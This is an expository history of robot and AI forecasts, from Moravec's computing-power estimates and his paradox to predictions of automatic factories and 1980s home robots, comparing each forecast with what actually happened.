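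McCarthy's published reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, dealt more directly with prepared surroundings. Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with conventional engineering, which had satisfied regulators that it would fail less than once in 10 million landings. McCarthy pointed out that such a system had radio signals to guide it to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows, which the aircraft would first have to distinguish from a road, would require AI. He considered driving a car in an uncontrolled environment harder still and said that AI techniques were not nearly ready for it. McCarthy and Lighthill thus held similar views of the state of the art in 1973, but disagreed about whether the research was worth funding.

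McCarthy also had complaints about AI research. Too often, he wrote, someone programmed a computer to do something no computer had done before and published a paper without explaining which mechanisms made it work or where they would fail, so readers could not tell whether the next task would take a month or thirty years. He also blamed the inventors of general problem-solving schemes, one of which Simon had co-written, for publishing predictions with dates that would have proved right only if the schemes had been as general as they believed. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that a chess program would play at master level by 1978, and he lost.

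According to the *Lighthill 1973 Report* page of an archive on British computing, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, and the next attempt at a major programme came only in 1982. Lighthill had predicted that disappointing results would reduce funding for robot building, and his report helped make that prediction true. Laboratories in the United States and Japan continued their work but didn't produce a household robot either, so the British cuts can't explain why none appeared anywhere.

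### Why a one-year-old is hard to imitate

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. It matched his own experience with the Cart, which had needed five hours to do what a toddler does in a minute.

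Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die before they could breed. He estimated that people have been capable of abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000 years, so natural selection has had thousands of times longer to improve sight and movement. These older skills are now so good that they work without conscious effort. Reaching for a mug feels simple because people are unaware of how their brain separates it from the background or decides how tightly to grip. Multiplying two large numbers feels hard because people do it slowly and consciously, using a brain that evolved for other things. But a programmer can copy the steps of multiplication because people can write them down, and nobody can do that for seeing a mug.

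Other researchers had similar ideas. Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Rodney Brooks of MIT argued in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once an animal can move about and react to its surroundings, because they took so little of evolutionary history to appear. He therefore gave up the detailed model of the world that Shakey had relied on. His robots instead had many small programs that connected sensors directly to motors, such as one to back away from obstacles and another to head for a goal. They were lively and insect-like, but Moravec objected that they behaved erratically when something misled a sensor, and that the method offered no direct way to specify a long sequence of actions, which a robot needs to clear a table and load a dishwasher.

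The evolutionary argument explains why engineers in the 1950s and 1960s underestimated sight and movement. They had never had to do these things deliberately, so they had no sense of how much was involved. The argument is weaker as proof that reasoning is easy. A long period of selection suggests that the human hand and eye are close to the best biology can do, and so hard to match, but it doesn't directly measure how much computation a task takes. Reasoning may also depend on the older abilities. Moravec thought that deliberate reasoning is effective only because unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it, and a machine without that knowledge may reason well about draughts but badly about plumbing.

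### The retina calculation

McCarthy used to say that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec disagreed, and tried to calculate how fast a computer would have to be. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. As he set out the calculation in 1998, the retina handles an image of about a million points, detects edges and motion at each point, and does this about ten times a second. A well-written program takes about 100 instructions for each detection. The total is

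1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run at about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match a retina. The whole brain has roughly 100,000 times the volume of a retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per unit of volume, a machine would need 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, to match it. Moravec separately estimated from the number of connections between neurons that the machine would also need about 100 million megabytes of memory.

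The main assumption behind Moravec's figure for the brain is that all brain tissue does as much useful computing for its size as the retina. He looked for support in chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Moravec could have called a tenth or a hundredth plausible too, so the match adds little support for his assumption.

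The date doesn't depend much on Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. By his account, a typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to work with. Reaching 100 million MIPS meant a 200,000-fold increase, or about 18 doublings. If computers doubled in power every year, as they seemed to be doing, they would get there around 2016. If they doubled every 18 months, it would be about 2025, and at the older pace of two years, about 2034. Even if matching the brain took 100 times more power than he thought, the date would move by less than seven doublings, or about ten years at the middle rate.

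His own forecasts moved over time for a different reason. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looked back on how they had changed.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a human brain | Computer he expected to provide them | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built with a budget like Apollo's | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
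| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot*, 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two dates assumed that governments would pay for a crash programme, which they never did. In the 14 years from 1974 to 1988, the expected date slipped by at least 36 years. After that it hardly moved, because the price of computing was dropping faster than Moravec had expected. This offset a tenfold increase in the computing requirement and a fall in the budget to a tenth.

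Moravec used the same reasoning to explain why earlier forecasts of intelligent robots had failed. From 1960 to 1990 the fastest computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines, so the power available to one AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. At that speed, a program could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS it could follow a more complicated patch of an image, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs running at 10 MIPS had already found objects in clutter, but they took about an hour. He expected that doing this quickly would require about 10,000 MIPS.

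Progress in the 1990s gave this explanation some support. Once robot builders had workstations of about 100 MIPS, vehicles that steered by camera began to cover long distances on ordinary roads, which had been impossible a decade earlier. More computing power was clearly necessary, and work in the 2020s would test whether it was enough.

### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec used his figures for computing power to draw up a schedule for robots. In his 2003 encyclopaedia article he compared the robots of the day to guppies and expected them to pass through the main stages of vertebrate evolution in less than fifty years. He argued that a human brain is about 100,000 times the size of a guppy's, and that computers would be 100,000 times as powerful within about 30 years if they kept doubling in power every year or two. He also argued that animals had taken about 200 million years to get from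 the first nervous systems to something like a guppy, while robots had covered similar ground in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of evolution would take robots 35 years.

| Generation | Expected | What it would do | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | About 2020 | Almost any simple chore, with a program for each | Late: only demonstrations and limited early products |
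| Mouse | Within a decade of the first | Improve at a job through rewards and penalties | Not yet due, though laboratory robots learn this way |
| Monkey | 2040 | Learn quickly by rehearsing in simulation | Not yet due, though simulated practice is common in research |
| Human | Before 2050 | Reason abstractly and generalise | Not yet due for robots, though software without a body can do some of it |

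Only the first date has passed. Moravec's lizard was modest compared with earlier forecasts. It would be the size of a person, follow a separate program for each chore, and often work inefficiently or stop when something happened that its program didn't cover. Even so, nobody was selling one in 2020. The later rows are more surprising, because researchers were using the methods he expected in the second and third generations before customers could buy the first.

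The animal names also make the schedule look better founded than it was, because Moravec rated robots mainly by their processing power. No robot of 2003 could look after itself as well as a guppy, which finds food, avoids predators and breeds in surroundings that nobody has prepared for it. If robots with a guppy's computing power couldn't do what a guppy does, there was little reason to expect robots with a lizard's computing power to match a lizard on schedule.

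Computing power arrived more or less when Moravec expected. Grace (2015) found hardware prices roughly in line with his earlier estimates, although by 2009 he thought computers would need another 20 or 30 years to match the human brain. In 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, and several times as many at lower precision. These operations are not quite the instructions Moravec counted, because a graphics card is fast only when it does the same thing to many numbers at once. Memory fell much further short, since his 100 million megabytes is about 4,000 times what that card holds. An affordable computer that meets his full specification for matching the brain has therefore not arrived yet.

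The price of a home computer can't be the whole explanation, though. The fastest supercomputer passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2005. If computing power had been the only thing missing, a rich laboratory could have demonstrated a robot with human abilities soon afterwards and waited for the price to fall. Moravec anticipated this objection in 1998, arguing that nobody would use such a valuable machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. His argument was reasonable at the time, but it no longer applies because companies now train AI models on far larger computers.

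His estimate covers the computing power needed to run a finished brain, but little of what it takes to produce one. A child's brain has been learning from its own body for years, in addition to what it inherits. Moravec saw part of this problem. He expected factories to train robot software on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine, which is close to how engineers now make learned robot controllers. He didn't estimate how much experience the training would take or where it would come from. A forecaster who uses his method today should therefore treat the date when the hardware is ready as the earliest plausible date for the robot. The method gives no upper limit on the delay after that.

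### Whether the paradox is true

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would require rating how hard each task in a representative sample is for people and for AI. People who cite the paradox usually think of chess and walking. They overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and the many that are hard for both, such as picking future hit songs or deciphering lost scripts. AI researchers seldom discuss either group because the easy tasks are too dull and the hard ones too discouraging.

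Leaving those groups out can create the paradox even when difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are unrelated. In a set of 400 tasks, for example, 100 might be easy for both people and computers, 100 hard for both, 100 hard only for people and 100 hard only for computers. Across all 400, knowing whether a task is hard for people does not help predict whether it is hard for computers. Without the first 200, every task that is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

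This is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox, that anything easy for a person is hard for a machine, but a weaker objection to what Moravec wrote. The essay *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* distinguishes the two and suggests that he probably meant only that reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take a great deal. He can be right about that even if thousands of dull tasks are easy for both people and machines.

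Narayanan also disputes the narrower claim. Moravec admired STRIPS as an example of machine reasoning, but programs of that kind worked only in closed worlds with complete rules. Narayanan considers AI reasoning still very much unsolved in law or scientific research, where the relevant facts are not all listed in advance. His other example is computer vision, which people cited as proof of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects.

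The vision example shows that a task can move from the hard group to the easy one within a few years. But Moravec had predicted that greater computing power would make perception easier for machines, and graphics chips supplied that power. He was less accurate about what would come next. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. By the mid-2020s, large language models could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, while robots still struggled with hand-eye coordination. If conversation counts as social interaction, at least one of the abilities he ranked as hardest was easier for computers than he thought.

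A fairer test of the paradox would use tasks that researchers did not choose for their difficulty. The RAND forecasts come fairly close, since nobody in 1964 knew which items would prove hard, and they show little sign of the paradox before the 2010s. Household chores are another useful list, since households choose them. Most adults can wash up, fold laundry, change a bed and clear a table without training, but in 2026 no robot on sale does all of these reliably in an unfamiliar home. This is evidence that the paradox holds for housework, but not that it holds for tasks in general.

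Narayanan's main worry is that people who believe robotics is inherently hard may assume they will have plenty of warning before robots threaten jobs. He calls this false comfort, because a breakthrough like the one in vision could come at any time. Moravec would probably have agreed, since he didn't think the difficulty was permanent and expected capable robots within a couple of decades. Even after a breakthrough, though, ordinary use can take years. Narayanan notes that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and many people are only now noticing them.

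## Forecasts of the fully automated factory, 1946 to 2026

A factory should be an easier place for robots than a kitchen, because its owners can design the building, the machinery and the product around them. If forecasts of automatic factories were also wrong, the untidiness of homes can't be the only reason robot forecasts fail. These forecasts began in 1946, before anyone had built an industrial robot. Eighty years later, factories use about five million robots, and nearly all of those factories still employ people.

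### Machines without men

In November 1946 the American business magazine *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", in which the Canadians Eric Leaver and John Brown argued that industry already had most of the parts for an automatic factory. Wartime engineers had developed instruments that measured a position or a temperature, circuits that compared the measurement with the required value, and motors that corrected the difference. Leaver and Brown wanted to combine these parts into machines that a manufacturer could rearrange for a new product instead of scrapping them.

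Engineers at the Ford Motor Company introduced the word "automation" at a conference in 1946, according to Time's *More Output = More Jobs*. In Rough Type's *Dawn of the automatic age*, Nicholas Carr writes that strikes were common in American factories after the war, and that military and industrial planners saw automation as a way to shift power from workers to managers. Managers tired of strikes had a reason to welcome forecasts of the fully automated factory, whether or not the machines were ready.

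One nearly automatic factory was already running. In the early 1920s the A. O. Smith company of Milwaukee had built a machine almost two blocks long that shaped and riveted flat steel into finished car frames. Time reported that 75 men ran it and that it made 10,000 frames a day, about 133 per man. But it could make only car frames, and Leaver and Brown were forecasting a factory that needed few workers and could also change its product, which was much harder to achieve.

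John Diebold, a young management consultant, popularised the idea in his book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952). He advised manufacturers to redesign the product and the process so that a machine could handle them, rather than copy the movements of human workers. The companies that later came closest to a workerless factory took this approach. Businessmen of the 1950s had a grander vision, in which a computer would start and stop production lines, correct faulty work, and inspect, pack and ship the goods. Time's *The Brain Builders* limited this vision to plants whose process could become "a preset, repetitive system", which left out much of manufacturing.

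### The Unimate at General Motors

According to Ayres and Miller's *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981), the inventor George Devol developed a device in 1945 that recorded instructions for a machine and played them back. Remington Rand wanted it for its Univac computer, but found it too slow and gave the patent back. In 1954 Devol designed a robot arm with a playback memory. He received the patent in 1961, and that year his business partner Joseph Engelberger had a Unimate robot working at a General Motors plant near Trenton, New Jersey. It lifted hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine, an unpleasant and dangerous job for a person.

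A magnetic drum stored the positions that a worker had taught the Unimate. To return the arm to each position, the controller opened hydraulic valves until the joint readings matched the stored values. It could also wait for an electrical signal, for example from the casting machine when its doors opened. Apart from such signals, the arm had no information about its surroundings.

This was enough for spot welding, in which a gun clamps two steel sheets together and passes a current through them. The securities analyst Paul Aron described the work in a background paper for *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), which covers a meeting that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment held in July 1981. A typical Japanese car body had 300 to 400 pressed parts, held together by 3,000 to 4,000 spot welds. Clamps put the parts in the same place on every car, and a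 weld a millimetre off target is usually still sound. Carmakers had previously used large machines that made many welds at once. They had to rebuild these machines for each new model, whereas a robot often needed only an hour of teaching.

Assembly is much less tolerant of errors. Ayres and Miller list arms on sale in 1980 that could return to within 0.3 millimetres of a set position, while a shaft may have only a few hundredths of a millimetre to spare in its hole. If the shaft arrives 0.3 millimetres off centre, it lands on the rim, and a playback arm keeps pushing until something jams or breaks. A person feels the contact and wiggles the shaft until it drops in. Engineers found remedies, such as a springy wrist that lets a shaft slide into a hole with bevelled edges, but these work only for certain shapes.

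Fetching parts was another obstacle. Ayres and Miller wrote that picking standard parts from a bin was trivially easy for people but exceedingly difficult for a robot. A child can follow the instruction "put the nut on the screw," they wrote, but a programmer had to specify everything for a robot, from how to hold the nut to a path that avoided collisions.

### The central computer of 1985

These limits had little effect on the forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s. In 1963 the mathematician Richard Bellman said that 2 percent of the population, with the help of robots and other devices, would be able to produce all of America's manufactured goods. Two years later he lowered the figure to 0.2 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Unions Should Gird for Robot Invasion* (1989) counted this among the most inaccurate predictions about robots. That is a little harsh on the 1963 forecast, which was right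 about the direction. Manufacturing employed about 9 percent of the US population that year and employs nearly 4 percent in the mid-2020s. But imports account for part of the fall, and no comparable advance in machinery accompanied Bellman's tenfold reduction.

Production engineers put dates on the automatic factory itself. The International Institution for Production Engineering Research ran a survey of the Delphi type, the same method RAND had used, and reached good agreement on 94 events. Of these, 24 strongly suggested that the automatic factory would be a full reality well before 2000. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, reprints three of the medians from a paper by an engineer at the machine-tool company Cincinnati Milacron:

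- By 1980, software for automating and optimising every step in making a part would be in wide use.
- By 1985, a central computer would control complete manufacturing plants, with full automation.
- By 1990, more than half of the machine tools produced would belong to systems that moved parts automatically between stations under a central computer.

All three forecasts were much too early for ordinary industry. In 2026 software can calculate the path of a cutting tool, but engineers still decide how to clamp the part and check the result. Baudin, a manufacturing consultant, points out that the forecasters expected a central computer to run the factory when small computers were already taking over individual machines. He also thinks the paper equated manufacturing with metalworking. That is the more serious mistake, because a computer can exactly describe a block of steel, which keeps its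 shape, but cloth, cables and rubber seals bend differently each time somebody picks them up.

### How many robots by 1990

By the early 1980s, forecasters could extrapolate from past growth in robot use. Ayres and Miller put the number of industrial robots in the United States at 200 in 1970 and nearly 5,500 at the end of 1981, an increase of about 35 percent a year. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, Hunt and Hunt (1983) expected growth of 30 to 40 percent a year to continue, and forecast that the total would rise from about 7,000 at the end of 1982 to between 50,000 and 100,000 in 1990. The Robot Institute of America, the industry's trade association, expected 75,000 to 100,000.

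Hunt and Hunt wrote their book partly to correct wilder claims. The futurists Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole had predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990. Even if industry had installed 150,000 robots, the highest figure Hunt and Hunt heard from optimists in the business, 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten for each robot. The US Secretary of Labor told an advisory committee that by 1990 half of the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists.

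For the congressional workshop, the analyst Eli Lustgarten projected that annual US robot sales would rise from 2,100 in 1981 to between 30,000 and 40,000 in 1990, worth almost $2 billion. Engelberger predicted $3 billion.

| Forecast for 1990 | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US robot stock, Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | Roughly 40,000 |
| US robot stock, trade association | 75,000–100,000 | Roughly 40,000 |
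| Annual US sales, Lustgarten | Almost $2 billion | About $400 million in 1989 |
| Annual US sales, Engelberger | $3 billion | About $400 million in 1989 |

The figure of 40,000 robots is approximate but consistent with reported sales. The Los Angeles Times reported that US sales peaked at about $500 million in 1985. Lustgarten's figures imply a price of about $71,000 a robot in 1981, and at that price peak sales would have been about 7,000 robots a year. Even eight years at that rate would have brought the total to only 63,000.

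Hunt and Hunt's lower figure was only about a quarter too high, and more accurate than RAND's date for robot servants. The sales forecasts were five to seven times the actual figure because sales had stopped growing by the end of the decade.

Lustgarten's paper suggests why. He expected assembly to account for perhaps 35 to 40 percent of the market in the late 1980s, once demand for spot welders had levelled off. Growth in the 1970s had come mainly from jobs that a playback arm could do, at a few companies. Six firms, three of them in the car industry, owned almost 30 percent of all American robots at the start of 1981. Assembly was supposed to become the source of growth once the carmakers had bought most of the welding and painting robots they needed, but robots still couldn't do most assembly work. Anyone who extended the trend in total robot numbers was assuming, usually without saying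 so, that engineers would work out how to automate assembly within a few years.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some computer scientists estimated that with enough research funding they could bring a flexible, intelligent robot to market within the decade. It would move freely in unstructured surroundings and do many tasks on command with little reprogramming. But the agency's staff thought that sight, touch and the ability to follow spoken instructions might be one or two decades from commercial use. Manufacturers started to sell robots with cameras in that period, but not the robot that the computer scientists described.

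Some robot forecasts of this period were too low. Japan's industry association originally estimated 1980 shipments at 43 billion yen, but actual shipments came to 78.4 billion, 82 percent more. Aron attributed some of Japan's success to lifetime employment, which gave workers less reason to fear robots, and to managers who would accept early losses. In one Japanese plant, costs rose by 30 percent in the first year after robots arrived, then fell in the second to 25 percent below the cost of manual production. Aron wrote that many American managers gave up after a first year like that.

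### General Motors under Roger Smith

General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and expected to have 14,000 by 1990. Roger Smith, its chairman from 1981 to 1990, saw automation as the answer to Japanese competition, and in 1982 the company set up a joint venture with the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc to make robots. Estimates of what General Motors spent on modernisation in the 1980s range from about $40 billion to $90 billion, but robots account for only a small part of these totals, which also include new car models and ordinary equipment.

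The company's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and cost more than $500 million. In press accounts of its first year, robots sprayed paint on one another, smashed windscreens or stood still while technicians searched for software faults, and output was around half of the planned 60 cars an hour. The Los Angeles Times described similar failures in car plants, including robots that put windscreens on the back seats. On an assembly line, a fault at one station can stop the others. If 100 stations in a row each work 99.9 percent of the time and no spare cars are stored between them, the line works about 90 percent of the time. If each station works 99 percent of the time, the line works about 37 percent of the time.

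General Motors built an experimental axle factory called Vanguard in Saginaw, Michigan, where robots did most of the work. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that the cost per axle was enormous because most of the machines were one-of-a-kind prototypes. The company called the plant a learning laboratory, and it was not a failure by that standard, but it did not show that a workerless factory would save money. By 1989 General Motors had drastically cut its purchases of robots.

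General Motors got better results from a cheaper experiment with Toyota. In 1984 the two companies reopened a closed factory in Fremont, California, with many of its former workers, Toyota's methods and fairly ordinary machinery. Womack, Jones and Roos reported in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that Fremont needed 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, while General Motors' plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31. Fremont also had about a third as many defects per car. The comparison shows that General Motors could have gained a great deal by organising people better, at a small fraction of what it spent on equipment, but it doesn't measure what robots can do, because Framingham was an old plant with little automation.

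The robots that General Motors kept did jobs suited to a playback arm. By 1989 they did most of the company's spot welding and painting.

### Factories that run in the dark

Some factories run without people for hours or days, which engineers call "lights-out" production. The economic case is clearest in machine shops. According to an engineering study in Lustgarten's paper, machine tools in low-volume plants cut metal for only 6 percent of the year. Second and third shifts that were not fully staffed accounted for 44 percent, and holidays and shutdowns for another 34 percent. A manufacturer could therefore raise output several times over by running its machines through the night, without making them faster.

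In the early 1980s Fanuc, which makes machine-tool controllers, motors and robots, ran its factories near Mount Fuji at night with almost no workers. During the day, workers clamped metal castings to standard pallets. At night, driverless carts took the pallets to the machine tools, and robots or automatic changers loaded them. Each machine took the cutting tools it needed from a rack. If sensors detected signs of a broken tool, that machine stopped and the others carried on. One person might watch from a control room. In the morning the day shift cleared the stoppages, removed the finished parts and, in the early years, assembled most of the robots by hand.

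Fanuc later automated more of the assembly. By the early 2000s, journalists reported that one of its plants produced about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Fanuc had unusual advantages. It made a narrow range of products in quantity, and their parts were mostly rigid and arrived in known positions. It also designed the products itself, so its engineers could change a casting that was hard for a robot to grip, much as Diebold had advised in 1952.

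The plants also depended on maintenance workers and on very reliable machines. Ayres and Miller gave the average time between failures for a commercial robot in 1980 as 400 hours. In a factory with 100 such robots,

100 robots × 720 hours ÷ 400 hours per failure = 180 failures in 30 days,

or six a day. To get through the month with only one expected failure, each robot would have to average 72,000 hours, which is more than eight years of continuous running. Manufacturers now quote figures in the tens of thousands of hours, so month-long runs have become plausible. The workers who replace worn tools, mend grippers and set up the next product are still necessary, even if none of them is in the building at night.

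Such factories can make other standardised goods too. Aron mentioned an unmanned, computer-run plant in Japan that made dry noodles. In 2024 the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing that, it says, can make more than 10 million smartphones a year on lines that run around the clock without production workers. If "automatic factory" means any factory whose machines can run for long periods without people, the forecast of 1946 came true decades ago. But Leaver and Brown had also hoped for machinery that could switch readily from one product to another, and even the best lights-out plants can't do this as readily as they hoped.

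### Baxter and the Model 3

Rodney Brooks, who had built insect-like robots that worked without a model of the world, tried to make factory robots easier to switch between tasks. His company, Rethink Robotics, launched Baxter in 2012 for about $22,000. It had two arms and a screen with a cartoon face. Springs in its joints let it sense and soften a collision, so it could work beside people without a safety cage. A worker with no programming experience could take hold of an arm, show it where to pick something up and put it down, and have the robot working within about an hour.

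Baxter made teaching cheaper, but its springs made it imprecise. It was also slow and could lift only about two kilograms per arm. Many light jobs in small factories, such as loading a machine or fitting parts together, require accuracy to a fraction of a millimetre. In 2015 Rethink released Sawyer, a more precise one-armed robot, but sales stayed low, and the company closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through. By then its Danish competitor Universal Robots had sold tens of thousands of arms. These could also work near people, but they had no face and were far more precise. Robots that worked near people could sell if they were accurate enough for ordinary factory jobs.

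Very large buyers also had trouble. In 2011 Terry Gou, head of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, announced a plan for a million robots within three years. Five years later the company had around 40,000. Phone assembly is hard to automate because it involves tiny screws, adhesive film and flexible cables, and the design changes so often that a robot cell may have only a year or two to earn back its cost.

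Tesla repeated some of General Motors' mistakes when it built the Model 3. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had described a factory so automated that it would look like an "alien dreadnought", and he planned to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla built 2,425 in the entire last quarter of that year. It had installed a complicated network of conveyors, which did not work, and later removed it. A robot that placed fluffy fibreglass mats on the battery pack often failed to pick them up, and engineers eventually found that the car didn't need the mats.

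In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, after adding an assembly line in a large tent, staffed mainly by people. It kept using hundreds of robots to weld and paint car bodies. Tesla had much better cameras and computers than General Motors had in 1985, but it still had trouble with final assembly. Musk later returned to the idea of replacing factory workers, this time with a humanoid robot called Optimus.

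### Five million robots

About 5 million industrial robots were in operation at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9 percent more than a year earlier and over twice as many as seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. In 1989 the International Labour Organization had forecast 10 million robots by 1999, a figure many experts at the time considered too high. If the stock keeps growing by 9 percent a year, it will reach 10 million in about 2033.

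Robots have also become much cheaper. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. If this refers to the 542,000 robots that the federation's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counted for 2024, the average price was about $31,000. The 1981 price of $71,000 is worth roughly $245,000 in 2024 money, so the real price has fallen by almost 90%, although the mix of robots has also changed. The grippers, fixtures, safety equipment and programming for one task now often cost more than the arm, and the price of the arm is no longer the main reason to keep a human worker.

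The ratio of robots to employees better indicates how close factories are to running without people. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives the federation's figures for 2024.

| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
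| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| World | 132 | 76 |

Even the most automated manufacturing sector in the world therefore has about eight people for every robot. The measure leaves out other automatic machinery and depends on how well a country counts its workers. The federation revised China's figure after the Chinese statistics office updated its labour data, and China now ranks 22nd, although it has the most robots of any country, about 2 million. Even so, no plausible correction to these figures would suggest that factories run without workers.

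Robots now weld and paint most car bodies, load machine tools, stack boxes and place components on circuit boards. People still do most final car assembly, including feeding wiring through the body, pressing in rubber seals and connecting hoses. They also sew nearly all clothes, change production lines over to new products, deal with parts that arrive bent or in the wrong place, and repair the robots. Manufacturers can automate some of these jobs one at a time by redesigning the product, as Fanuc did, if they expect to make enough units to cover the cost. People are usually still cheaper for short runs, flexible materials and designs that change often.

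## Robots sold for the home, 1980 to 2019

In the early 1980s, a few small American companies began selling robots to families. Their founders had just watched home computers grow from hobbyist kits into a large industry, and they expected robots to do the same. The Christian Science Monitor's *Personal robots* (May 1984) reported that people in the business believed they already had all the necessary parts and only had to combine them.

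### HERO, TOPO and Hubot

Heathkit, an electronics kit company, released HERO 1 in 1982. It was a small wheeled robot with sensors for light, sound and motion, a sonar range finder and 4 kilobytes of memory. History of Information gives the price as $1,500 for the kit or $2,500 assembled, with an arm and a speech synthesiser, and notes that the robot could not do any practical task. The arms on personal robots could lift at most half a pound (about 230 grams), less than most dinner plates weigh.

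Nolan Bushnell, the founder of Atari, started a company called Androbot, which sold a machine called TOPO. It looked like a cartoon ghost and could talk, but it had no arm, no onboard computer and not even a collision sensor. An Apple II computer elsewhere in the house steered it by radio. A machine that senses nothing would not meet the ISO definition of a robot, and Ohno (2018), in *Robotic, But Lovable*, also doubts that TOPO was one.

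Hubot was a robot butler with a television for a face. Its makers advertised it as "a personal companion, educator, entertainer and sentry", according to the Computer History Museum's *Hubot robot*. Paleotronic's *The Future That Wasn’t* (2018) describes its radio, tape deck, Atari games console and computer. The owner could drive it along a path with a joystick, then press a button to make it repeat the path. The Unimate worked the same way and had the same weakness. If somebody moved a chair into the path, Hubot could at best bump into it and stop.

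The most advanced of these machines was Gemini, which Arctec started selling in 1985. It kept a map of the home, plugged itself in to recharge, obeyed spoken commands and recited poetry, but it had no arm.

| Robot | Price | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|
| HERO 1 | $1,500 as a kit, $2,500 assembled | 14,000 |
| RB5X | Up to $5,000 with all options | 800 |
| TOPO I | $795 | 120 |
| Hubot | $3,495 | About 75 |
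| Gemini | $8,995, later $6,995 | About 60 |

Most of these sales figures come from Ohno, and they are rough. Atari Explorer, a fan site, puts sales of the first TOPO at about a thousand, while Ohno writes that Androbot made only 650. HERO was the one clear success, and by 1984 it had outsold every other robot in the world. But it was a teaching aid for industrial electronics courses, and Heathkit sold it mostly to universities and training centres. Douglas Bonham, who ran its production, told the Monitor that everyone kept calling HERO a personal robot even though the company insisted it was an educational one.

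### Four million robots by 1990

In April 1984 the consultant Jean-Michel Gabet estimated that American homes had about 4,000 personal robots. He predicted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Putting a personal robot to work around the house* that they would have 4 to 5 million by 1990, with robots in about 5 percent of households. That would have required the number to more than triple every year for six years. He also expected the basic price to fall to about $1,000 within three years.

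The five models in the table sold about 15,000 units in total, many of them to schools. Even if other makers sold the same number, Gabet's forecast was more than 100 times too high. Hunt and Hunt's forecast of industrial robots for the same year was far closer, because it extrapolated from sales of a machine that already did profitable work.

Others made forecasts like Gabet's. Joseph Bosworth, who founded the company that made the RB5X, said that domestic robots would be respectable in four to five years and on sale at Sears, the department store, in six. Nelson Winkless, who had written several books on robots, expected a boom within two or three years that would be much bigger than the personal computer's. *Robots and Systems* (1984) reported that fifteen companies making small robots in Britain had a combined turnover of £5 million, and that most estimates for the end of the century exceeded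 £1 billion.

Some evidence against these forecasts was available at the time. The Monitor reported in May 1984 that getting personal robots to talk, roll around and pick up light objects had taken ten times the money and effort that pioneers had expected a few years earlier. That underestimate doesn't seem to have made the pioneers' next estimates more cautious. Reporters were not always careful either. In April the newspaper had written that robots could already seek out dusty areas to vacuum, but in May it reported that the RB5X's makers had only a prototype vacuum, which did not work well enough to sell.

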